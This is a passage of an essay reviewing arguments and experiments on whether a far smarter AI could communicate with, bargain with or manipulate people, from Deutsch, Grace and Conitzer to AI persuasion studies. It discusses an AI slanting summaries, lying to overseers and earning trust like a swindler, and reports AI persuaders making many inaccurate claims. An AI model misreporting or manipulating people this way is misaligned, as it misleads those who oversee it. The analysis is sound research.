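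If the threshold that matters is whether a species can accumulate knowledge at all, humans and a far smarter agent would both be past it. *How Smart Are Humans?*, another LessWrong essay, develops this idea by supposing that humans are perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their lead to language. Acquiring language may not be a repeatable step, so AI might not get a second gain of that size. We might then end up with "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", and people could still talk to such AIs.

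Part of the evidence for this is poor. The essay mentions children who grew up without human company and supposedly seemed no smarter than animals, but few such cases are well documented. The writer concedes that Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation, was also severely abused, so nobody can tell how much the lack of language held her back. But the argument doesn't depend on these children, because it requires only that language would give any species a large advantage, whatever its intelligence.

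A commenter replied that human language is a primitive way of passing on knowledge. A brilliant surgeon can spend years training a student who never becomes as good as she is, while an AI could copy itself, and two AIs might merge. The commenter added that humans probably came to dominate the world almost as soon as they were clever enough, so they likely have only a crude form of whatever gave them their lead. If that is right, a more intelligent agent could have a much more developed form of it.

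But copying and merging are ways for AIs to communicate with each other, and they don't prevent an AI from talking to a person. They could still leave people collectively unable to keep up. In the discussion of the first essay, someone imagined being awake for only one day each month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to feel overwhelmed after only a few such days. That person would understand every sentence the neighbours said but still lose track of what was happening in the town.

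The first essay leaves open whether there is another threshold above the human level, and says no one has reason to be 90% confident that there is. This seems fair, since one past threshold is weak evidence about whether there will be another.

### Deutsch on universal understanding

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no such threshold exists. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people did for centuries with pencil and paper. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then we could never explain part of the world, and Deutsch considers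 this no better than believing in the supernatural.

The first half of Deutsch's reply relies on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. An old laptop could in principle do whatever a supercomputer does. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, he attributes this to the laws of physics and thinks it applies to everything physical objects do. Brains are physical objects, so he concludes that a human and an AI can have the same range of thoughts. He also guesses that every true AI would be a person, by which he means a general-purpose explainer like us.

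In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked how this fits with the differences between people. In an American literacy survey, 21–24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel wondered whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could learn to, unless they had brain damage. He thinks they lack the right ideas and motives, like an acquaintance of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families get very similar scores on intelligence tests. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured factor in how adults treat the children might explain this. That is possible, but he did not say what the factor was.

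Another of Deutsch's answers is a bigger problem for the view that talking can close the gap. He guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install one by changing its neurons. If so, an ape has the hardware to understand quantum theory, yet nobody can explain the theory to an ape. So even if human brains could in principle run whatever program a far smarter agent runs, the agent might not be able to explain its thoughts to us in words.

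Deutsch therefore also needs the claim that humans, unlike apes, already have a program that lets them learn any explanation. He thinks humans gained this ability in one jump. Number systems are a simple example of such a jump. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, while ten digits arranged by place value can represent any whole number. But the same ten digits can't represent one third without new notation. Someone who had only thought about whole numbers might believe the system could express every number. Humans may be in a similar position, because we can't list the ideas we are unable to have.

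One commenter on the post thought their kindergarten self could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea why they were doing it or how it related to anything else. A person with unlimited paper might likewise be able to carry out every step of an AI's reasoning and still not understand it.

Being "limited only by time and memory" can still be a severe limit in practice. An agent that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does almost three years of human thinking in a day. If its reasoning can't be shortened, nobody could follow the first day's work before the agent had moved on to something else. Deutsch would say that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Perhaps they could, but this would narrow the gap without helping anyone still on the weaker side of it.

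Conitzer is more doubtful than Deutsch about what unaided human brains can understand. He mentions that people still don't seem to have a good intuitive understanding of quantum theory, a century after physicists developed it. But physicists can calculate with the theory and use it to build lasers, so an idea can be useful even when it is very hard to picture. Humans may not need complete understanding for most of their dealings with a far smarter agent either.

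### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) defends a more modest view in *We Don't Trade with Ants*. People sometimes give the title as a reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with us rather than kill us. They mean that humans are so much smarter and stronger than ants that we can take whatever we want from them. Grace thinks this is wrong about ants, which could do useful work that we can't get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, digging tunnels, carrying glue to a crack or checking for smoke inside a wall. Attacking them would get us at most their dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of our food.

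She estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 in sugar. She allows $5 because the ants might want more than subsistence. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, it moves about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over us, but they suggest that ants do have something to sell.

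Grace's explanation is that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell a colony which job needs doing or make it understand that it would be paid. Ants may also lack the concepts, or the memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes ago. Yet both sides could gain from very little communication. We would only need to get across that if the ants all left the kitchen, we would put a plate of honey in the garden.

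AI systems can already talk to us. Grace argues that a deal needs only a few shared concepts, however many others the smarter side has. She is replying to the possible objection that a far smarter agent would see us as unable to communicate because we lack so many of its concepts. The comparison with ants would hold, she says, only if humans were better than AI at many jobs and AI were willing to pay us handsomely, but it could not tell us so or even warn us to get out of the way.

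Shared language removes one reason to think a smarter agent would ignore us, but it doesn't make trading with us worthwhile. Ants can do things we can't because they are tiny and numerous, whereas Grace concedes that AI systems will probably do everything humans do at some point, and that we will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AI may become very powerful before that happens, so people might keep a range of niche jobs for a while. How long they keep them depends on the conditions for exchange in Mohseni's model, such as how independent the AI is, and good conversation doesn't change those conditions much.

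Talking also takes time, and a much faster agent would have to wait a long time, relative to its own speed, for each human reply. It could leave the conversation to a slower program that uses fewer resources, but only if the deal was worth even those resources.

Grace's best answer is that it can be worth offering even a creature with no skills something to move. Telling people to leave a site may take less effort than removing them by force. But this wouldn't necessarily be good for them. Ants that leave the kitchen for honey are better off than if we had poisoned them, but they might have preferred that nobody had built a house there. A family that gets a month's notice before a data centre replaces its village also loses a great deal, though it can at least ask for more time.

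Communication gives the weaker side another kind of bargaining power by letting it announce commitments. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver commits to going straight and makes sure the other knows it, the other does best to swerve, however clever he is. But the smarter driver can make the same commitment, and may think of it first. The commitment also won't work against an opponent who wouldn't mind a crash.

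### Aligning humans with ants

Grace assumes that both sides can describe what matters about a deal in words they share. Conitzer's chapter is the main challenge to this assumption. He argues that a far smarter agent will probably have options that humans could not have dreamed of and that our concepts don't fit well. He can't give an example, since a human who could describe such an option would have thought of it. He therefore uses the gap between ants and humans instead, and imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. The chapter consists largely of short imagined memoirs by these humans.

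In three of the memoirs, a fungus spreads through the ant colonies. Each time, the humans are free to study the world and they identify the fungus, but the ants have limited what the humans may do about it.

In the first version, the humans keep their usual duties of building bridges and killing predators while the colonies collapse. Afterwards they have more time for research, because the few surviving ants need fewer bridges.

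In the second version, the humans may help the ants only by giving them information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants die.

In the third version, the humans may act on their own theories as long as the ants could recognise what they are doing. They may not use an antifungal, because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand. Instead, they steer infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from going near them. This slows the fungus, but many colonies still collapse.

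Another memoir describes what could go wrong if the restrictions were lifted, which is the obvious response. In it, the ants have made humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. The humans cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies so that they can spear them, but some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants would have preferred no humans at all, but they couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain to them afterwards what an anteater farm is.

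The ants therefore can't supervise the humans unless they allow only what they can understand, and then they lose most of the help that humans could give. The humans could instead try to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences does this and decides, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

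The Council is conscientious and manipulates nobody, but the ants take no part in its decisions. So a large gap in intelligence could end social dealings in the narrow sense even when the smarter side means well.

Conitzer's ants can hardly communicate, however, so the fungus stories would go differently with people. In a village where nobody has heard of germs, a visitor could say, "Something too small to see is killing your neighbours. It spreads by touch. This powder kills it, but your bread will taste bitter for a week." The villagers could ask whether the powder is safe for babies, and then decide. They would understand little of the chemistry but know roughly what they were choosing between.

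People could also set conditions on results without understanding the methods. If the ants had been able to insist that anteaters eat fewer ants than before, the farms would have broken that condition, even though no ant knew what a farm was. But such a condition covers only the results that someone thought to mention. A plan might leave everyone alive and well fed but change something that people had never thought to protect.

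Conitzer would probably reply that germs are an example humans are able to understand. Language keeps us within reach of a smarter agent only if nothing important is permanently beyond what we can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. This is a good reason for caution, but nobody can be confident that something important is beyond us either. He also allows that many alignment researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as an AI that is vastly better than us in some respects but has only a decent general understanding of the world. He considers such systems more realistic than ones that are slightly smarter than us in every way. With an AI of such uneven abilities, people would have a much better chance of explaining what they want and understanding the answer.

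### Fair and slanted summaries

Even when an agent can describe a plan's results in ordinary words, it has to decide which results to mention. Suppose it designs a flood barrier for a town. The barrier has ten important consequences, six welcome and four unwelcome, and the town council has time to hear about three. Of the 120 possible selections, 20 include only welcome consequences. The councillors might hear that the barrier will protect 3,000 homes, lower insurance premiums and give the town a promenade. All of this could be true, but they couldn't tell from the summary whether the agent had left out a year of construction noise or the loss of the fishing industry.

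Lay people have the same problem with human experts. A patient can't usually tell whether a surgeon has described an operation fairly, but she can ask a second surgeon who gains nothing from performing it. When an agent is far more intelligent than people, the only second opinion of comparable quality might come from another AI, which could share the first one's bias. Researchers have proposed formal methods for checking the claims of a more capable system. Without such a check, the councillors depend on the agent's honesty.

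The councillors can ask questions, which gives them an advantage over ants and dogs. If the agent never lies, they can get information that the summary left out by asking which consequence the fishermen would like least. They can do this even if none of them understands how the barrier works. The question is less useful when the agent has to guess what people would mind, because it may guess wrong. If the agent lies, the question might only produce a more convincing lie.

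People can also check the agent's predictions by waiting to see what happens. If the agent predicts that the barrier will hold back the next spring tide, the town will know by April whether it was right. After a few correct predictions, the councillors would have some reason to trust it. But results that take thirty years to appear, or that nobody knows how to recognise, can't be checked in time. A good record on small matters is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave when more is at stake, since a swindler may pay the interest on his first few loans promptly so that he can borrow a much larger sum.

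## The view that greater intelligence gives little extra influence

Some sceptics doubt that a far smarter agent could get people to do what it wanted, an assumption behind most of the views so far. They accept that an AI might become far better than people at science or engineering, but they think its advantage would be smaller at changing people's minds. If they are right, its attempts to manipulate people might often fail.

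### Bones, cats and elephants

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman go through Bostrom's list of superpowers and are sceptical about social manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen the "diminishing returns" to an advantage in intelligence.

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that the further ahead anyone plans, the less a sophisticated method of prediction gains over a rule of thumb. A good weather model easily beats guesswork for tomorrow, but for a day two months away it does little better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries are similarly hard to predict far ahead, because so many people are reacting to one another. They therefore expect an AI engineer to have a large advantage over a human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have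 little or none over a human one.

Barak and Edelman support this view with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85. Doctors scored about 1.2 but earned a third as much as these chief executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, which starts about three standard deviations above the mean.

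The figures suggest that leading people takes more than the abilities the army tested. But they don't show how much influence a brilliant person could have, because many brilliant people prefer other careers, such as medicine. They also cover only differences between humans, and the test scores are probably a poor measure of how well someone reads other people.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, makes a similar point with a joke in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) passed on to its readers. Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into its carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. Cegłowski compares Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, to an AI on a server that can act only by talking to people. In a second version,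 Einstein, who was apparently quite muscular, can grab the cat, but then he is using force rather than intelligence, and the cat may fight back hard. Cegłowski adds that Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus in the 1930s, but the emus scattered and won.

The jokes are weaker evidence than they seem. Most owners do get their cats to the vet. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and an AI that failed to persuade one person could try another, or pay somebody. The Australians, without becoming any more intelligent, later had more success against the emus with bounties and fences.

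In a more serious argument, Cegłowski doubts that a sufficiently smart mind could imitate any less intelligent one, however differently the two work. People are much smarter than cats but still can't think like one. If understanding others depends more on being similar to them than on being intelligent, a far smarter agent might read people badly. This seems most likely for an AI that developed with little human contact. It seems less likely for one that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, though such an AI could still misread things that people seldom write down.

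In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) questions whether greater intelligence necessarily brings much greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormously more power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to us as a human stands to a mouse, and Davis asks what would happen if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no noticeable control over what mice do.

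In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, which quotes Davis, one commenter argued that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology. This is again the view that human power comes mostly from accumulated culture. Another commenter replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both comments fit Davis's claim that power doesn't rise in proportion to intelligence, but neither shows that power will stop rising above the human level.

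The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that the advantages Bostrom has in mind are much larger than an elephant's advantage over a mouse. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a human could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. No mammal has an advantage like this over another, so comparisons between mammals tell us little about it.

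Thinking faster would help an AI in mathematics, where it could work without waiting for anyone. It would help less in a conversation, because the listener still answers at human speed. The AI learns no new facts about the listener between replies, however much it thinks.

MIRI adds that an AI could have a decisive advantage without being all-powerful, just as humans have one over chimpanzees. But humans got that advantage by clearing forests and building guns and cages, not by persuading chimpanzees. So even if the sceptics are right that greater intelligence gives little extra influence over people's minds, a far smarter agent could still be dangerous because of what it could build.

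Davis also points out that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, since people are reluctant to trust someone who seems completely amoral. He thinks an AI that understood this could fairly easily be made to follow human morality too. MIRI objects that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it. This also answers Stinson's puzzle about the paperclip machine.

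### Arguing with a rock

One reader replied to Barak and Edelman that people are also much smarter than rocks but can't persuade a rock of anything. A listener must be complex enough for an argument to affect it. A dog can't follow a philosophical argument, so no such argument will make it give up a bone. Humans can follow one, which gives a speaker many more ways to influence them.

The reader also noted that an owner tugging at a bone isn't using everything humans know about dogs. With months of training, people get dogs to guide the blind, and a trained dog will drop a bone on command. A company that analyzes data on millions of users to get more clicks on its ads is trying much harder than the owner. Parents hold back as well. A story about a monster inside the toy might make a small child drop it at once, but it might also cause weeks of nightmares, so most parents wouldn't think of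 telling it. The failures of owners and parents therefore show how much decent people can do in a few minutes, and an agent with more time or fewer scruples might achieve more.

Our failure to persuade dogs also tells us little about whether a far smarter AI could persuade us, because the comparison keeps the speaker the same and changes the listener. Argument becomes less effective as the listener goes from an adult to a toddler, a dog and finally a rock, because each understands less than the last. With a far smarter AI, the gap in intelligence would widen because the speaker improved, and the listener would still be an ordinary adult who could understand promises, threats and reasons.

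Complexity also helps a listener resist influence. A toddler may believe that a coin has vanished when an adult would look in the other hand. An adult can notice that two stories conflict, ask why a stranger is being so generous, or remember a similar trick from last year. So a more complex listener is open to more kinds of influence but better at detecting some of them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

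Influence therefore need not rise or fall steadily as the gap in intelligence widens. It might rise quickly at first, as the speaker learns to avoid clumsy mistakes, and then level off because the listener's own wishes limit it. The less intelligent side can also have influence that its intelligence doesn't explain, as dogs do over their owners. We can't tell how much influence one side will have just from how much smarter it is.

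### Limits on predicting people

More intelligence can't make up for missing facts. Suppose an AI wants to persuade a widower to sell his house. He promised his wife before she died that he would keep it, and he has told nobody. The AI might guess that he is attached to the house, but it can't work out the promise from his bank statements however long it thinks. It could ask him, but then it would depend on his willingness to answer.

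A second limit on prediction is that small causes can have large effects. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures everything a thousand times more precisely can predict only ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects what a person decides. Plenty of human behaviour is stable anyway. A nurse who has come to work every Monday for six years will probably come next Monday.

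Even when people are unpredictable, an agent that talks to them can adjust after each reply. So the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman emphasise hinders an elaborate secret plan more than it hinders an AI that people consult every day.

People can also change when they learn that someone is modelling them. Suppose a campaign discovers that a woman signs petitions when a neighbour asks, so it sends one. If she hears about this, the next visit may make her suspicious. The campaign could then include her suspicion in its model and send a stranger, but she might expect that too. In the extreme case, if she is determined to defy any prediction she hears about whether she will choose tea, no announced prediction can be correct. An agent can avoid this by keeping its predictions secret, as long as she doesn't work them out.

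### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

The campaign and the woman are each reasoning about how the other reasons. A far smarter agent could presumably do this to a greater depth than any human, and people sometimes imagine its social skill as being like a chess player's ability to see many more moves ahead. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had computer players compete in simple games to find out how much the extra depth helps.

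The players differed in their order of theory of mind. Suppose Ben is playing rock–paper–scissors against Ann, and both have mostly chosen paper so far.

- With *zero-order* theory of mind, Ben considers only what Ann has done. He expects paper again and plays scissors.
- With *first-order* theory of mind, he considers how the game looks to Ann. She has seen him choose paper, so she will probably play scissors, and he plays rock.
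- With *second-order* theory of mind, he considers that Ann may be doing the same to him. She expects him to play scissors and will therefore play rock, so he plays paper.

Each higher order adds another step. The players didn't know their opponent's order, so they tried the predictions from each order available to them and gave more weight to those that had recently been right.

The experiments used four games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Three were ordinary rock–paper–scissors and two five-move versions of it, one where each move loses to one other and one where each move loses to two. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, both players have tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one in each round. The higher token wins the round, and players can use each token only once, so a player who plays the 5 early is weaker later. For the first three, each trial was 20 games in a row between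 the same pair, and results were averaged over 500 trials. For Limited Bidding, each trial was 50 games in a row, and there were 50 trials.

De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order players clearly beat zero-order players in all four games, and that second-order players usually beat first-order players by a somewhat smaller margin. Third-order players barely beat second-order ones. In Limited Bidding, where scores could range from −1 to 1, third-order players averaged above 0.1 only against opponents that never learned. Fourth-order players gained almost nothing over third-order ones. When these two played each other in two of the rock–paper–scissors games, the faster learner usually won. Players more than one order ahead did about as well as those exactly one order ahead.

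In these games, someone who chooses each move at random, with equal chances, can expect to break even against any opponent, however intelligent, but not to win. People are bad at producing random sequences, though, so a clever opponent can exploit the patterns in their play. In the simulations, players with theory of mind generally did worse in the version where each move loses to two others, because an opponent often has two equally good replies and is harder to predict.

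The pattern also appears outside games with a winner and a loser. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, simulated trading and again found diminishing returns above the second order. *Negotiating with other minds* studies negotiation between parties who don't know everything about each other. First-order theory of mind helped them only a little, but second-order helped a lot because it let the players think about how to communicate what they wanted. Human participants also used second-order reasoning when their computer partner did.

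Humans therefore already have much of the benefit of reasoning deeply about others. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* cites a 2004 model by Colin Camerer and colleagues in which people reason an average of about one and a half levels deep. An agent that reasoned twenty levels deep would probably gain little from the last seventeen. It might even do worse if it assumed people were reasoning more deeply than they were, unless it could fall back on simpler predictions, as the players in the simulations could.

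The simulations are good evidence against imagining superhuman social skill as very deep strategic reasoning, but much weaker evidence about an agent that knows more about people or learns about them faster. All the players knew the rules, saw every move and had at most five moves to choose from, so they differed in depth of reasoning and learning speed but not in knowledge of each other. A con artist's advantage over his victim usually comes more from knowledge, such as knowing that she has a grandson who is abroad. The contests between third- and fourth-order players also suggest that learning faster can matter when extra depth doesn't.

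### How much the best message gains

An illustrative calculation can show how prediction and sheer quantity each contribute to persuasion. Suppose an AI can write many different messages asking people to support a new tram line. Some work better than others, and their effects on the probability that a listener agrees follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. So about two-thirds of the messages are within 3 points of the average one. The AI sends a single message, the one it predicts will work best. Its expected gain over an average message is

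gain = r × 3 × m,

where r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and m is how many standard deviations above average the best message is likely to be. For 1,000 messages, m is about 3.24.

The AI gains about 10 points if it predicts perfectly (r = 1), but only about 2 if r is 0.2. In the second case, most of the apparent advantage of the message with the highest predicted effect comes from prediction error, just as the top scorer on an unreliable exam is partly lucky.

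Writing more messages helps surprisingly little. With a million messages, m is about 4.86, so a perfect predictor gains about 15 points and one with r at 0.2 gains about 3. Going from a thousand messages to a million raises the gain by only half, whereas doubling the predictions' accuracy doubles it.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 messages | about 2 points | about 10 points |
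| Best of 1,000,000 messages | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The AI could also improve its predictions by testing the messages. If about half of the listeners agree, trying each of 1,000 messages on a different group of 280 people would give an r of about 0.7 and a gain of about 7 points. The test would take 280,000 people but no great intelligence, and a large company could run it today.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, including that of a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If a few messages were far more effective than the rest, as a false story about a grandson in hospital is more effective than most requests for money, the best of a million could gain much more than 15 points. A far smarter agent might also write better messages on average, which would add to the gain however well it chose among them.

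The results in the table also depend on the assumed spread of 3 points. The AI that sold heat pumps gained so much from knowing each homeowner's reactions because a homeowner was certain to buy after some messages and certain to refuse after others. If a message wins over some people but puts off others, its average effect can be small even though its effects on individuals are large. An AI that knew those individual effects could then gain far more than the table shows. Experiments that measure how much AI persuades people can help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

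Repeated contact would change the calculation. If the AI gained 2 points in each conversation and none of the effect faded, ten conversations would gain 20 points. If the accumulated effect halved before each new conversation, the gain would level off at about 4 points. The AI would also learn about the listener, and if that raised r from 0.2 to 0.6, the best of 1,000 messages would gain about 6 points each time instead of 2. But the listener would learn too, and after several conversations about the tram line, she might notice that each had ended with the same request.

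## What experiments show about AI influence on people

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. A control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. If the first group ends up 10 points closer to the AI's side than the control group, the effect is 10 points.

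### AI against champion debaters

If the sceptics are right that greater ability adds little influence, even a very capable AI should be only slightly more persuasive than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the research. In the first three experiments, an AI or a human argued for one of ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

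The human persuaders came from four groups: 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

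| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

By the researchers' main estimate, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

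The human persuaders differed surprisingly little. Within a group, the standard deviation between individuals was about 0.7 points, and champion debaters with years of competition and a day's preparation beat ordinary online workers by less than 4 points. So the sceptics seem to be right about differences between humans, but the AI's lead over the champions was larger than the champions' lead over the online workers.

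Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close this gap by coaching 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The second way was to slow the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were the best humans in the study. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could say in the time. It could have had this advantage without understanding its listeners better than the debaters did.

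In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The sums were small, though, and someone who gives a few pence might still refuse to give £500.

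Most of the influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI didn't give detectably more than the others.

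### Where the persuasiveness comes from

If intelligence itself makes an AI persuasive, larger models should be more persuasive than smaller ones. A 2024 study of single written messages found diminishing returns to model size, which suggested that persuasiveness might soon level off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults.

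One change was that the AI could now hold a conversation. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Persuasiveness also rose fairly steadily with the computing power used to train a model, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. Each further gain of that size therefore takes ten times as much computing power as the last, but there was no sign of the gains stopping.

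A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models post-trained by their own developers, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

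The researchers also tried post-training of their own. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the AI drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is the same kind of message selection calculated earlier, but with far fewer messages. The method made a small open model, which anyone can download, as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. It did much less for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar.

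| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | about 1.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | about 3.5 points |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, open models | about 2.3 points |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, commercial models | about 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | about 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the listener | about 0.4 points |

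The researchers also told the models to follow one of eight strategies, and supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Some strategies that sound more psychologically astute, such as framing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The small gain from personal information fits poorly with the manipulation claim, which says that the smarter side's power comes from knowing how each person will react. The models received the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some conditions nine further facts such as age, ideology and party. None of the methods of using this information gained more than a point. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 people, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81%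 higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. But the persuader differed as well as the information, so the comparison can't show how much the information contributed.

Nine facts and a short explanation are also very little to know about someone. A friend of twenty years knows far more, and so might an AI that had read all of a person's messages. The experiments show that today's models gain little from such a brief profile, but they don't show what a better predictor could do with a much more detailed one.

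### Facts, falsehoods and reasons

The number of factual claims an AI made best predicted how persuasive it was. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the contest with the debaters, the slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and versions of the AI.

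This looks a lot like reasoning with people. Participants who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood by the AI, but these ratings fell only about half as much. Charm seems to matter less than one might expect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI's flattery affected how they experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions.

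However, Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. A person who changes her mind for either reason may be reasoning well. But people might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. An AI that relied on this would be exploiting a shortcut in their judgement.

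The claims also got less accurate as the models became more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by about 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

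Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't notice false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

In one condition of a 2025 experiment, researchers told a model to invent information. It made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims may not have caused the persuasion. They may instead be a by-product of saying a lot quickly.

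Conspiracy theories make this question easier to study because most of them are false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI could lastingly reduce people's belief in such theories, but it remained unclear whether AI would be equally good at increasing belief. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

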